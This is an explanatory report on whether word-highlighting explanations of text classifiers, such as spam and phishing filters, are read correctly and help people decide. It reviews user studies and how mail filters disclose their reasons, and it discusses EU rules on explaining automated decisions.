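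Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that a classifier relies on a bad cue found in 5 per cent of texts, and you see nothing wrong in the highlights for ten random texts. The chance falls only to 37 per cent, even if the method always marks the cue, you always recognize it, and a sound classifier never causes a false alarm. In practice it falls by less, because methods miss cues and people overlook them. If the bad cue isn't a word, clean highlights hardly change the chance, however many you read.

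People can search for a wrong cue more efficiently by using submodular pick to avoid repetitive messages or, if they already suspect a cue, by looking at messages that contain it. They can also test the classifier on messages from a different source, which doesn't require suspecting a cue first. The score of 57.3 per cent on new web pages would have exposed the newsgroup classifier without any highlighting, although it wouldn't have identified "Posting" as one of the words to remove.

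## How do people read highlighted words, and do they decide better?

A developer who notices a suspicious highlight can run more tests on the classifier, but someone deciding whether to trust a flagged e-mail usually has only the message and its colours. Researchers have studied whether people grasp the scores that the colours represent, whether they can then predict how the classifier will label another message, and whether they judge messages better with the highlights. People can succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

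### The same red on different words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested how people read highlight colours. They showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from English reviews, with the words highlighted in different strengths of red. The workers understood the red as each word's influence on a program that judged whether reviews were positive or negative. For each sentence, they rated how important one word was "to the model", from 1 to 7. But the researchers had chosen the shades at random, so a word's shade had no connection with its length or meaning. Any link between those properties and the ratings had to come from the readers.

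Nobody can say whether a medium red deserves a 4 or a 5, so there were no correct answers to compare the ratings with. Instead, Schuff and colleagues used a statistical model to find out whether people rated words differently when the shade was the same. The shade had by far the largest effect, so people mostly did follow the colours. But several things that should have made no difference also changed the ratings:

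- Ratings rose with the length of the word up to about eight letters and then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may explain the rise but not the fall.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- Ratings crept up over the course of the 150 sentences and were still rising at the end.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings than neutral ones.
- A word got a lower rating when other words in its sentence were darker.

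The workers' comments help explain some of this. One rated "Best" in "Best Electrician in Florence" only 2 because the other words were a deeper red. Another rated a red full stop 3 because they couldn't see why it would matter. That is reasonable for someone reading reviews, but it misreads the highlight, because punctuation can matter a great deal to a classifier. In Graham's second filter, "free!!" was much stronger evidence of spam than "free".

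Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers and an imaginary fact-checking program. They then ran a third study with 60 people, using real scores they computed with integrated gradients. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, used sentences from Wikipedia, with random shades for 64 people and Shapley-based scores for another 36. The table shows which influences the researchers detected in four of these five groups.

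| Influence on the ratings | English reviews, random shades | German sentences, random shades | English reviews, real scores | Wikipedia, random shades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Repeated exposure | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no |
| Darker words in the sentence | yes | no | yes | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes |

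Word length is the only influence in the table that appeared every time, and it appeared in the fifth group too. A "no" may mean only that the study was too small to detect the effect. In the study with real scores, for example, each person saw just 50 sentences in ordinary colours, which left less time for ratings to drift. None of these influences would make most readers mistake a white word for a dark red one. They matter more when a reader compares two words with similar scores.

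### When "New" changes how people see "York"

Jacovi and colleagues also tested whether the colour of one word affects how people read the next. They identified pairs of words that form a phrase, such as "New York", by combining grammar with a measure of how strongly the words are associated in ordinary text. When the shades were random, people's ratings of a moderately shaded word shifted toward the shade of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase. A dark "New" therefore made "York" seem more important. When neighbouring words didn't form a phrase, the effect reversed, so a dark neighbour made a word seem less important.

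With Shapley-based scores, the word on the right now mattered within a phrase. It pulled ratings of pale words toward its own shade and pushed ratings of moderately shaded words away from it. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this happened because the Shapley-based scores of neighbouring words depend on one another. They present their results as proof that such effects exist in one plausible setting. The evidence doesn't support a broader claim, since the direction of the effect depended on where the scores came from.

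The phrase effect makes interactions between words even harder to display. When "gift" and "card" are coloured separately, readers may still join them, as they normally do in English, and see a combination that the classifier never used.

### Corrected colours and bar charts

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in their third study, one of which was to correct the colours. They used the statistical model from the first study to predict how important each word would seem, then darkened the words that people would probably underrate and lightened those they would overrate. They repeated this until the predicted distortion was small. For "I remain unhappy.", this removed 84 per cent of the predicted distortion. That figure comes from the model, so the correction still had to be tested on people.

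The other remedy was to draw a bar for each word. All the bars have the same width, so a long word doesn't get more colour than a short one, and readers can compare each bar with a fixed top and bottom. Each of the 60 participants saw 50 sentences with ordinary colours, 50 with corrected colours and 50 with bars.

The corrected colours stopped the ratings from drifting as people saw more sentences, but they replaced the original effect of word length with a different one that was just as distorting. The bars removed the effect of word length. Most other distortions remained with both remedies. People still compared words within a sentence when they saw the bars, although Schuff and colleagues had expected the fixed scale to prevent this.

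Bars seem the better choice where exact scores matter, because they deal with the most consistent distortion and a developer can use them without first studying how a particular group of readers sees colours. But even a score that is easy to read shows only how much a word influenced the classifier, and the reader still has to work out why.

### The story that connects the words

*A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (Sajad U P, 2025) gives LIME scores for a message that warned of unauthorized actions on an account and threatened to end the service unless the recipient confirmed their identity within 30 minutes. The word that counted most towards phishing was "your", with a score of .28, while "account" had .10. "Termination" had −.05, so it counted slightly against phishing. Highlighting all influential words in one colour would have hidden these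 differences. Most people who saw "account", "unauthorized" and "termination" highlighted would wrongly conclude that the detector had responded to the threat.

Schuff and colleagues attribute such mistakes to people's habit of understanding a program by analogy with their own minds. People also highlight text for many reasons, such as to summarize it, memorize it or point out something surprising. A reader who sees five highlighted words has to guess why they were highlighted, and may take them for a summary of the message when they are only the five words with the highest scores.

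Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, found the same habit with a table of housing data. In a trial run, participants saw names such as "crime rate" and relied on their own ideas about crime and house prices instead of reading the explanation. The researchers therefore renamed the five features F1 to F5 before testing LIME and a Shapley-based method on 46 people. Researchers can't do the same with an e-mail, because its readers see words such as "password" and know what they mean.

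Some programs now explain their decisions in prose. Sajad U P's detector passes its decision and the top words from LIME to a small language model, which turns them into a sentence or two of plain English. In one test, the detector wrongly flagged a genuine e-mail warning about a new sign-in, with a confidence of .59. The generated explanation gave "urgency tactics" as the reason. The e-mail did contain the word "immediately", but LIME's top ten words didn't include it or any other word expressing urgency. They included "your", "security" and "account". The explanation is easier to read than a list of scores, but it states as fact something the scores don't support.

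### Predicting the classifier's next decision

If people understand a classifier correctly from its highlights, they should be able to predict its output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. The classifier labeled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

In one test, students studied 16 sentences with the classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new sentences. They then studied the same 16 with explanations and predicted again. In the other test, they saw a sentence with the classifier's decision and predicted what it would decide after some of the words had changed, first without an explanation of the original decision and then with one. Hase and Bansal made sure that the classifier had classified half of the sentences correctly and half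 incorrectly, so students couldn't succeed just by judging the sentences for themselves.

They compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME marked five words with their weights.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as a word whose presence makes the same decision very likely.
- The decision-boundary method changed the sentence step by step until the decision changed.
- The prototype method showed a similar example and the words that made it similar.
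- The composite combined all four.

Before seeing explanations, students were right about 63 per cent of the time on the film reviews. The table shows how much this changed over both tests and the students' ratings of how well each explanation showed the classifier's reasons.

| Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
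| LIME | +1.0 | −8.6 to +10.6 | 4.78 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | −7.7 to +11.1 | 3.86 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | −6.0 to +13.4 | 4.45 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | −15.2 to +11.3 | 3.85 |
| Composite | +3.8 | −7.3 to +14.9 | 4.47 |

None of the changes is clearly different from zero. The intervals are so wide that LIME could have helped or harmed by several points, so the study doesn't show that highlights are useless for prediction. Students also saw the same items twice, and a second look may have helped them a little even without an explanation. When the task was to predict from a table of personal data whether the classifier would put someone's income above $50,000, LIME raised accuracy by a statistically significant 11 points. Explanations that work for a short list of named facts may not work for sentences.

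Students rated LIME highest on the film reviews, although its measured benefit was close to zero. Hase and Bansal tested whether students who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict the classifier's output correctly. For text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points. They found no evidence that ratings predict usefulness, but they did not rule it out. A survey in which users call highlights clear or helpful is therefore weak evidence that the highlights help them.

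A highlight can help people predict how a classifier will label a changed sentence. In one of their examples, the classifier called "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" positive, and LIME marked "funny" and "moment" as the main reasons. The changed version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept both positive words. After seeing explanations from LIME or the prototype method, people correctly predicted that the decision would stay the same in five of six answers, compared with three of six before.

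The other sentence was "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The new version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the classifier's decision changed from positive to negative. After the students saw explanations, only seven of thirteen answers were right. LIME's formula started at .91 and gave each of the five marked words a weight below .04, so it predicted a positive decision even with all five removed. Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME had missed the words the decision depended on. The new words may also have contributed to the wrong answers. "Devoid" wasn't in the original sentence, so no highlight of that sentence could have shown how strongly the classifier would react to it.

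### Changing a verdict without being able to predict it

Some students told Hase and Bansal that they couldn't remember what they had learned by the time they had to make predictions. The students also couldn't test their ideas on the classifier. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) addressed both problems in a larger study with 173 crowd workers. The classifiers separated genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People get only about 60 per cent right on this task, compared with 90 per cent for the BERT classifier in the study.

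Each person first guessed the classifier's verdict on a review. They then had three minutes to edit the review to make the classifier less confident or change its verdict. They could reword the text and remove irrelevant details, but they couldn't change what the review said about the stay. As they typed, they saw the classifier's new confidence and, in most groups, new highlights. A test review without highlights followed every two practice reviews. People tried an average of 225 versions across the 20 practice and 10 test reviews.

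Besides LIME and integrated gradients, the researchers tested highlights from a simpler linear classifier trained to imitate BERT. They trained it on BERT's predictions for 13,700 more reviews, and it reproduced those predictions 88 per cent of the time. One group saw highlights based on the linear classifier's word weights. Another group also saw lists of the 20 words that counted most for each class.

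| Help during practice | Verdicts guessed correctly | Verdicts changed in practice | Verdicts changed in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Weights from the linear imitation | 60.5% | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same weights and the word lists | 55.7% | 40.6% | 31.6% |

No kind of help made people clearly better at guessing. Integrated gradients helped them edit while the highlights were visible, but not in the test. The group with word lists still changed almost a third of the verdicts in the test, more than twice as many as the group without help, and this difference was clear. The improvement from the imitation's weights alone was less certain.

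The word lists are a global explanation, and they helped these readers more than the usual local explanations did. One likely reason is that the same 40 words appeared throughout the practice, while the highlighted words changed with every review. People used the lists in the test, where 18 per cent of the words they inserted and 17 per cent of those they deleted came from them.

People in the LIME group used the highlights, so inattention can't explain why LIME failed to help. The first word they replaced came from the most strongly highlighted fifth of the review 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent if they had ignored the highlights. They followed their highlights more closely than the other groups followed theirs, but editing the words LIME marked lowered the classifier's confidence less.

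Seeing a classifier's exact word weights helped people change its verdicts during practice, but much less in the test. Arora and colleagues gave another group the true weights of a linear classifier, a kind of model that people usually consider easy to understand. During practice, this group changed 37 per cent of the verdicts, compared with 8 per cent for people without help. In the test, the figures were 16 and 15 per cent. The group with weights lowered the classifier's confidence by about 3 points more in the test, but the interval for that difference just includes zero. They guessed correctly 54.5 per cent of the time, compared with 53.1 per cent for people without help.

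Guessing a classifier's verdict on a review is harder than editing the review to change it, because guessing requires adding up all the evidence. Changing the verdict takes only a few words that push the score in the right direction. According to Arora and colleagues, an earlier study of programs that estimated property values found that people could predict a linear model with two features but not one with eight, which is far fewer than the number of words in a hotel review.

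### Better decisions, or just more agreement?

Someone with a suspicious e-mail needs to decide whether to click, not predict the filter's verdict. Arora and colleagues point out that few studies had tested whether explanations help people with the original task. Lai and Tan did test this in 2019, with the task of spotting fake reviews. Results from such a task are hard to interpret, because if people are right 60 per cent of the time and the classifier 90 per cent, people can reach 90 per cent by copying its verdicts without reading the highlighted words.

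Readers who copy the classifier also accept its mistakes, which researchers call over-reliance. Suppose a filter classifies 90 of 100 messages correctly. Without highlights, a reader accepts 81 of the 90 correct verdicts and overrules 5 of the 10 wrong ones, so the reader is right about 81 + 5 = 86 messages. With highlights, the reader finds the filter more convincing, accepts 87 correct verdicts and overrules only 1 wrong one, and is right about 87 + 1 = 88.

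The reader is now more accurate, but catches one mistake instead of five, and would have been right 90 times by accepting every verdict. To do better than the filter, a reader has to overrule more wrong verdicts than correct ones. A useful highlight should therefore make wrong verdicts look less convincing than correct ones. To test this, a study needs messages that the classifier gets wrong and a group that sees the verdicts without highlights.

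Jalali and colleagues review experiments on other tasks in which manipulated explanations increased people's trust in biased models. People also lost trust when an explanation didn't match their own way of deciding. Both reactions favor plausible explanations over faithful ones. But Arora and colleagues mention a study of a program that estimated people's ages from photographs, in which highlights had no effect on trust.

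### Twenty people and ten e-mails

Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *PiMRef*, directly tested people's decisions about phishing, but with a different kind of highlight. PiMRef is a detector that identifies who the sender claims to be and checks the sender's address against that organization's official ones. It flags the message if they don't match and the text asks the recipient to do something. For example, it would flag an invitation that claims to come from a computer-security conference but was sent from an unofficial address. The highlights mark the claimed identity and the request rather than ranking words by their influence on a score, so the study can't show whether highlights from LIME or Shapley values would help.

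The 20 volunteers were aged 22 to 29 and had backgrounds in computer science. After a five-minute lesson on phishing, they judged ten real e-mails, half of them phishing. The researchers randomly assigned ten people to see the plain e-mails and ten to see them with PiMRef's explanations. The group with explanations was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the group without. They also took less time, 37 seconds per e-mail instead of 50. Those who saw the explanations rated them 4.7 out of 5 for helpfulness.

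The 23-point difference is large, and random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much to begin with. The choice of e-mails is a bigger problem, because all five phishing messages were invitations from conferences or journals, and all five genuine ones were security notices about accounts. Liu and colleagues chose the notices because their urgent tone resembles phishing, which made them harder to recognize as genuine. But anyone who noticed the pattern could have sorted all ten e-mails by topic, and highlighting the claimed sender may have made the pattern easier to notice.

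Participants could answer "unsure", which counted as wrong, so some of the improvement may have come from people who would have leaned toward the right answer anyway and became more willing to give it. The study also had no group that saw only PiMRef's verdict. If the explanations revealed which messages the program considered phishing, participants could have scored well by agreeing with it.

PiMRef's false alarms would make a good test of over-reliance. In a separate evaluation, it flagged a genuine newsletter from the US tax authority because a mailing service had sent it from "govdelivery.com". The explanation would be accurate, since the address doesn't belong to the tax authority, but a reader who trusted it would reject a genuine message. Liu and colleagues don't report how participants handled such mistakes.

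The statistics are also less certain than they look. Liu and colleagues report a highly significant difference, calculated from ten accuracy figures per group, but their table doesn't show whether each figure is for a person or an e-mail. If the figures are for people, they suggest that similar volunteers would improve by roughly 14 to 32 points on the same ten e-mails. If they are for e-mails, they provide little evidence of how other people would do. In either case, the result doesn't support predictions about new people reading new e-mails.

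Sajad U P's pilot study had more participants but a narrower scope. Thirty volunteers recruited through social media entered any e-mail they liked and saw the detector's verdict, its confidence and a generated explanation. They gave an average of 4.34 out of 5 to the statement that the explanation clarified the result, and 4.22 to the statement that it was concise and essential. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether participants could tell phishing from genuine mail. Sajad U P describes it as exploratory and not meant to support general statistical conclusions.

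More volunteers wouldn't have fixed this, because with 30 people the average of 4.34 is already accurate to within about 0.2. The average measures opinion, and Hase and Bansal found no sign that people's opinions about an explanation predict how much it helps. The pilot supports only the conclusion that these volunteers found the sentences clear. The PiMRef study supports a stronger conclusion, that pointing out a false identity can help young, technically trained people with a particular set of e-mails.

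Smaller benefits take much larger studies to detect. Suppose highlights raise people's accuracy from 75 to 80 per cent. A study would need about 1,100 judgments in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual significance level. If each person judges ten e-mails and every judgment is independent, that is about 110 people per group. In practice it would take more, because someone who misjudges one phishing e-mail is more likely to misjudge the next.

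## Who should be shown the words that got a message flagged?

The volunteers in the phishing studies acted as recipients deciding whether to trust an e-mail. The filter's decision also matters to the developer who maintains the filter, the analyst who reviews its alerts and the sender whose message didn't arrive. These people need different information, so a display that helps one may be useless to another.

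### Several people, one decision

Suppose a filter flags any message that scores above 2.5, and a travel agency's newsletter scores 3.0. The words "free" and "claim" add 1.1 and the other words add 0.4. The remaining 1.5 comes from a failed authentication check, which means the filter couldn't confirm that the newsletter came from the agency's domain.

The developer needs these numbers, along with the scores of many other messages, to judge whether a failed check should count for 1.5. Martens and Provost warn that totals for a whole test set may not show a developer exactly what is wrong, so individual cases are also useful. They distinguish developers from managers, who have to approve a classifier before it goes into use and answer complaints about it afterwards. Managers mainly worry about how many harmless pages or messages the classifier will block, which the highlight for one message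 can't show.

The analyst has to understand every alert before acting on it, even if no one disputes it. A highlight can save time by pointing to the relevant sentence. But the analyst also needs the rest of the message and the evidence against the alert, because a convincing highlight can lead people to accept a wrong verdict.

The recipient only has to decide whether to open the newsletter, delete it or move it to the inbox. The explanation "we couldn't confirm who sent this" helps more with that decision than the word "free" highlighted in red, because the recipient can phone the agency and ask if it sent the newsletter.

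The agency wants to know what to fix. If it sees only the two highlighted words, it may delete them, which would lower the score to 1.9 and get the newsletter delivered. But it still wouldn't know about the failed authentication check, which will count against its next newsletter too. Fixing the authentication instead would lower the score to 1.5 without removing any words.

Martens and Provost's third group, customers, doesn't include anyone in the agency's position. Their customer is an advertiser who wants to know what sort of pages her advertisements appear on. A publisher whose page loses advertising because of a mistake has no separate role in their scheme, although they mention that the advertising business serves publishers too. Publishers and blocked senders have the strongest reason to look for mistakes, but they also have an interest in the outcome. Martens and Provost note that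 adjusting a classifier to match a user's ideas can make it less accurate, because the user may be wrong. A complaint about "free" is therefore a reason to check the word's weight before deciding whether to lower it.

A person under suspicion needs more information than the agency does. Suppose a threat detector flags "I will hurt you" and highlights "hurt". Even if the highlight is faithful, it shows only that the detector responded to the word, not that the writer meant harm. The writer may have been quoting a film. To answer the suspicion, the writer needs to see the whole message and know what they are suspected of and whether a person read the message before anyone acted on it.

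### What mail filters disclose

Gmail has shown a brief explanation above every message in the spam folder since March 2012. Czajka (2012), in *Learn why a message ended up in your spam folder*, announced the feature for Google and hoped it would help people learn about scams. Folderly's *Spam Reasons and Triggers*, a help page from a company that advises businesses on getting their mail delivered, lists three of these explanations:

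- The message is in a different language from the one the recipient's messages usually use.
- Gmail has identified many messages from the sender's domain as spam.
- The message is similar to others that Gmail has identified as spam.

These categories don't highlight specific words. Folderly tells senders that the third means they have "content issues", but the explanation doesn't identify which part of the content is responsible.

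Google says in *Learn how Gmail blocks your messages* that it may block a message because it contains words that look like spam or because its sender has a history of sending spam. Google warns on another page that unauthenticated messages might go to spam. Neither statement lists any words. Gmail's explanation of why a message was flagged appears in the recipient's spam folder, where the sender can't see it. Google refers organizations that send mail to Gmail users to its general guidelines for senders.

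A category can be wrong, just like a highlight. A reader of Spam Resource's *Gmail* (2025), a blog post about nine reasons Gmail gives for filtering messages, commented that newsletters they received had started going to spam. Gmail's stated reason was that the reader had reported them as spam. The reader denied this and guessed that the newsletters were really being filtered because they had gone unopened for a while. This is one unconfirmed complaint, and the reader may have clicked the wrong button. But the reader couldn't check Gmail's reason, and a short, confident sentence gives people even less to check than a highlight does.

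Microsoft's mail service for organizations also reports a category, such as spam or phishing, and a score for how likely the message is to be spam. It puts both in the message's technical headers, which administrators read and most recipients never see.

SpamAssassin, a free filter that administrators can run on their own servers, gives more detail. It can list every rule a message triggered and the points each rule added, so an administrator can check the total against the threshold. The list for the travel newsletter might contain one rule about authentication and another about free offers. This is close to a complete account of the decision and includes evidence that isn't in the words. But the list shows rule names and doesn't mark words in the message. One line may also stand for many words, because SpamAssassin's rules can include the result of a word-counting classifier much like Graham's.

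POPFile is the only mail filter discussed so far that coloured the words themselves. It showed them to the person whose mail it was sorting, who had good reason to want accurate sorting.

### Showing lawyers the decisive passage

Lawyers who review documents for a lawsuit can see the text that led to a classification. In American cases, each side has to hand over the documents that fall within the other side's request, called responsive documents. Companies use classifiers to find them among hundreds of thousands of documents. *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that shows the reviewing lawyer a passage of 50 to 200 words. A passage suits the task because a document is responsive if any part of it is.

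The tool cuts each document into overlapping passages and scores them in three ways. The first is to run the classifier on the passage alone. The second is to remove the passage from the document and measure how far the score falls, as a share of the original score:

passage score = [*f*(document) − *f*(document without the passage)] / *f*(document)

If removing the passage raises the score, the passage gets 0. The third way is to add up the contributions of heavily weighted keywords in the passage and divide by their total for the whole document. The first two closely resemble sufficiency and comprehensiveness but use passages instead of scattered words, so the classifier at least gets text that somebody wrote.

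Mahoney and colleagues tested the tool on documents from a finished case. Lawyers had read 688,294 documents, found 41,739 responsive and marked the passage in each that made it responsive. The test used almost 24,000 of the responsive documents, leaving out those whose marked passages were very short, very long or impossible to locate exactly. A passage chosen by the tool counted as a match if it overlapped the lawyer's passage by more than half the length of the shorter one. The table shows how often the highest-scoring passages included a match, for documents the classifier had found responsive.

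| Passages shown | Passage alone | Passage removed | Keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 50 words | 33.5% | 33.2% | 16.3% |
| Five of 50 words | 67.2% | 62.7% | 54.4% |
| One of 200 words | 53.8% | 54.2% | 33.5% |
| Five of 200 words | 86.7% | 84.6% | 81.6% |

The average document had 39 passages of 50 words. With that many passages, a random choice would match a typical lawyer's passage about 5 per cent of the time, so 33.5 per cent is much better than chance. The 86.7 per cent is less impressive, because the average document had only ten passages of 200 words and the tool showed five of them. Combining the three scores hardly improved the results.

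Keywords did worst. The keyword method used only 100 of the classifier's 20,000 words, so many passages contained none of them and scored zero. Mahoney and colleagues suspect that this explains the result, so it doesn't prove that words are a poor way to find the right passage.

All of these figures measure agreement with a lawyer, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. This matters less to a lawyer who only has to decide whether a document is responsive than it would to a developer, because any responsive passage is enough for that decision.

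Mahoney and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that built the tool, conclude that lawyers could judge at least a third of the documents from a 50-word passage alone. That seems reasonable when the passage is clearly responsive. Otherwise, the lawyer still has to read the rest of the document, since the tool may have picked the wrong passage.

The tool also found documents that a classifier had missed. Mahoney and colleagues trained a classifier to find messages about protecting manatees among the e-mails of Jeb Bush, a former governor of Florida. One chain of e-mails scored 34.82 out of 100, below the threshold of 50, although a passage in it about speedboat races in manatee habitat scored 86.95 on its own. The rest of the chain, where the discussion had moved on to administrative matters, scored only 2.92 and lowered the overall score. Someone who saw explanations only for flagged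 documents would not have seen that passage.

### Openness and security

Lawyers can see whole passages without much risk because the people who wrote the documents aren't trying to get them past the classifier. But disclosing which words count in a mail filter can help hostile senders reword their messages. Martens and Provost mention in a footnote that authors may write differently once they know how an algorithm processes their documents, but they don't study the problem.

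An operator can make an explanation look innocent while the classifier relies on something unacceptable. The more the operator keeps secret, the harder it is for anyone else to discover this.

The best compromise is probably to decide separately what each group may see. Developers, analysts and independent auditors can see the words and their scores, because the operator knows who they are and can hold them to confidentiality. Senders can get reasons that are safe to publish. For example, telling the travel agency to authenticate its mail gives spammers little help, since authentication makes a sender easier to hold responsible. Such advice doesn't help an honest sender whose ordinary vocabulary resembles spam, such as a clinic that writes about the drugs spammers advertise. That sender needs an appeal to someone who can see the words and correct the decision.

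The case for disclosure is stronger when a decision can lead to someone losing their job or being investigated. An operator may still have good reasons for secrecy, but it shouldn't be the only one to judge those reasons.

### Reasons under the Digital Services Act

European Union law requires reasons for some automated decisions, though none of the three rules discussed here mentions highlighting. Of the three, Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) concerns messages most directly. It applies to hosting services, which store content for their users and include social networks. A service must give a user a statement of reasons if it removes or demotes their post, stops their payments or suspends their account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms.

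The statement must include the facts the service relied on, any use of automation, the law or term in question, why the content breaks it and how the user can challenge the decision. A highlight could supply some of the facts, but a post with "hurt" marked in red and nothing else would clearly fall short, because the user wouldn't know which rule they had broken.

Article 17 also doesn't require a statement for spam, which is described as "deceptive high-volume commercial content" in Prighter's copy of the text, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. For other content, the service owes a statement only if it knows the user's electronic contact details. Most mail filtering probably falls outside the article anyway, since someone who writes from another provider isn't normally a user of the service that filtered the message.

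### The mobile phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are made by automation alone and have legal or similarly significant effects. Sending a newsletter to a spam folder is unlikely to qualify, but automatically closing someone's account might.

The leading case on what this information must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2025. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated credit check. She asked how the check worked. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet, which had carried out the check, hadn't told her enough, and the court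 responsible for enforcing that decision asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do.

The Court of Justice of the European Union says in its press release that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. It may be appropriate to tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

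Commentators disagree about how much detail this requires. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reads the ruling as requiring detailed information on the data and formulas. The data protection blog datenschutz notizen emphasizes explanations that people can understand, and quotes the court's requirement that they be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible". The second reading fits the court's words better, since a formula that nobody understands wouldn't meet that requirement.

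The case was about credit data, so applying it to text takes some interpretation. The phrase "actually applied" seems to rule out a highlight that is plausible but not faithful. A faithful highlight would show which words the company used, but it wouldn't describe the procedure. The court's suggestion about changed data is closer to a minimal set, or to running the classifier again on a changed message. An explanation such as "Without this sentence, the program would not have flagged your message" is short and easy to understand, and it is true if someone has run the test.

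### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation where other EU law doesn't already do so. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person can ask the organization that used an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

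The right to an explanation covers only the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure. The law firm Reed Smith names education, employment and migration among the areas. The list includes classifiers that filter job applications but not ordinary spam filters. It also includes some police uses, although other laws can restrict the right.

The date when the right takes effect is harder to establish. Under the current rule, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, except for certain listed parts. Article 86 is not among them, so it applies now. In July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as the official text on EUR-Lex shows. The Future of Privacy Forum, in its *EU AI Act Implementation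 Timeline* (2026), and the law firm Steptoe both conclude that the amendment did not change the general date.

But the postponed rules include the ones that classify a system as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts organizations using systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules start, unless the design later changes significantly. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless. A company that screens job applications with an existing program could therefore argue that it doesn't yet have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. That argument follows the Act's wording closely, and a court may have to settle it.

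The Act's introductory text, as published by Springlex (2024), adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organization, takes this to mean that people must be able to challenge a decision effectively. According to an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a research programme, the new right will probably make only a limited difference, because the GDPR already contains a similar one and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems.

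A highlight alone wouldn't be enough for someone affected by a decision, because it doesn't show what part the system played. If a program ranks job applications and a recruiter reads only the top twenty, a rejected applicant needs to know that nobody read her application, and that the program ranked it low because it didn't mention a driving licence. Highlighting words in her application couldn't show her that those words were missing. If she were told, she could reply that she has a licence.
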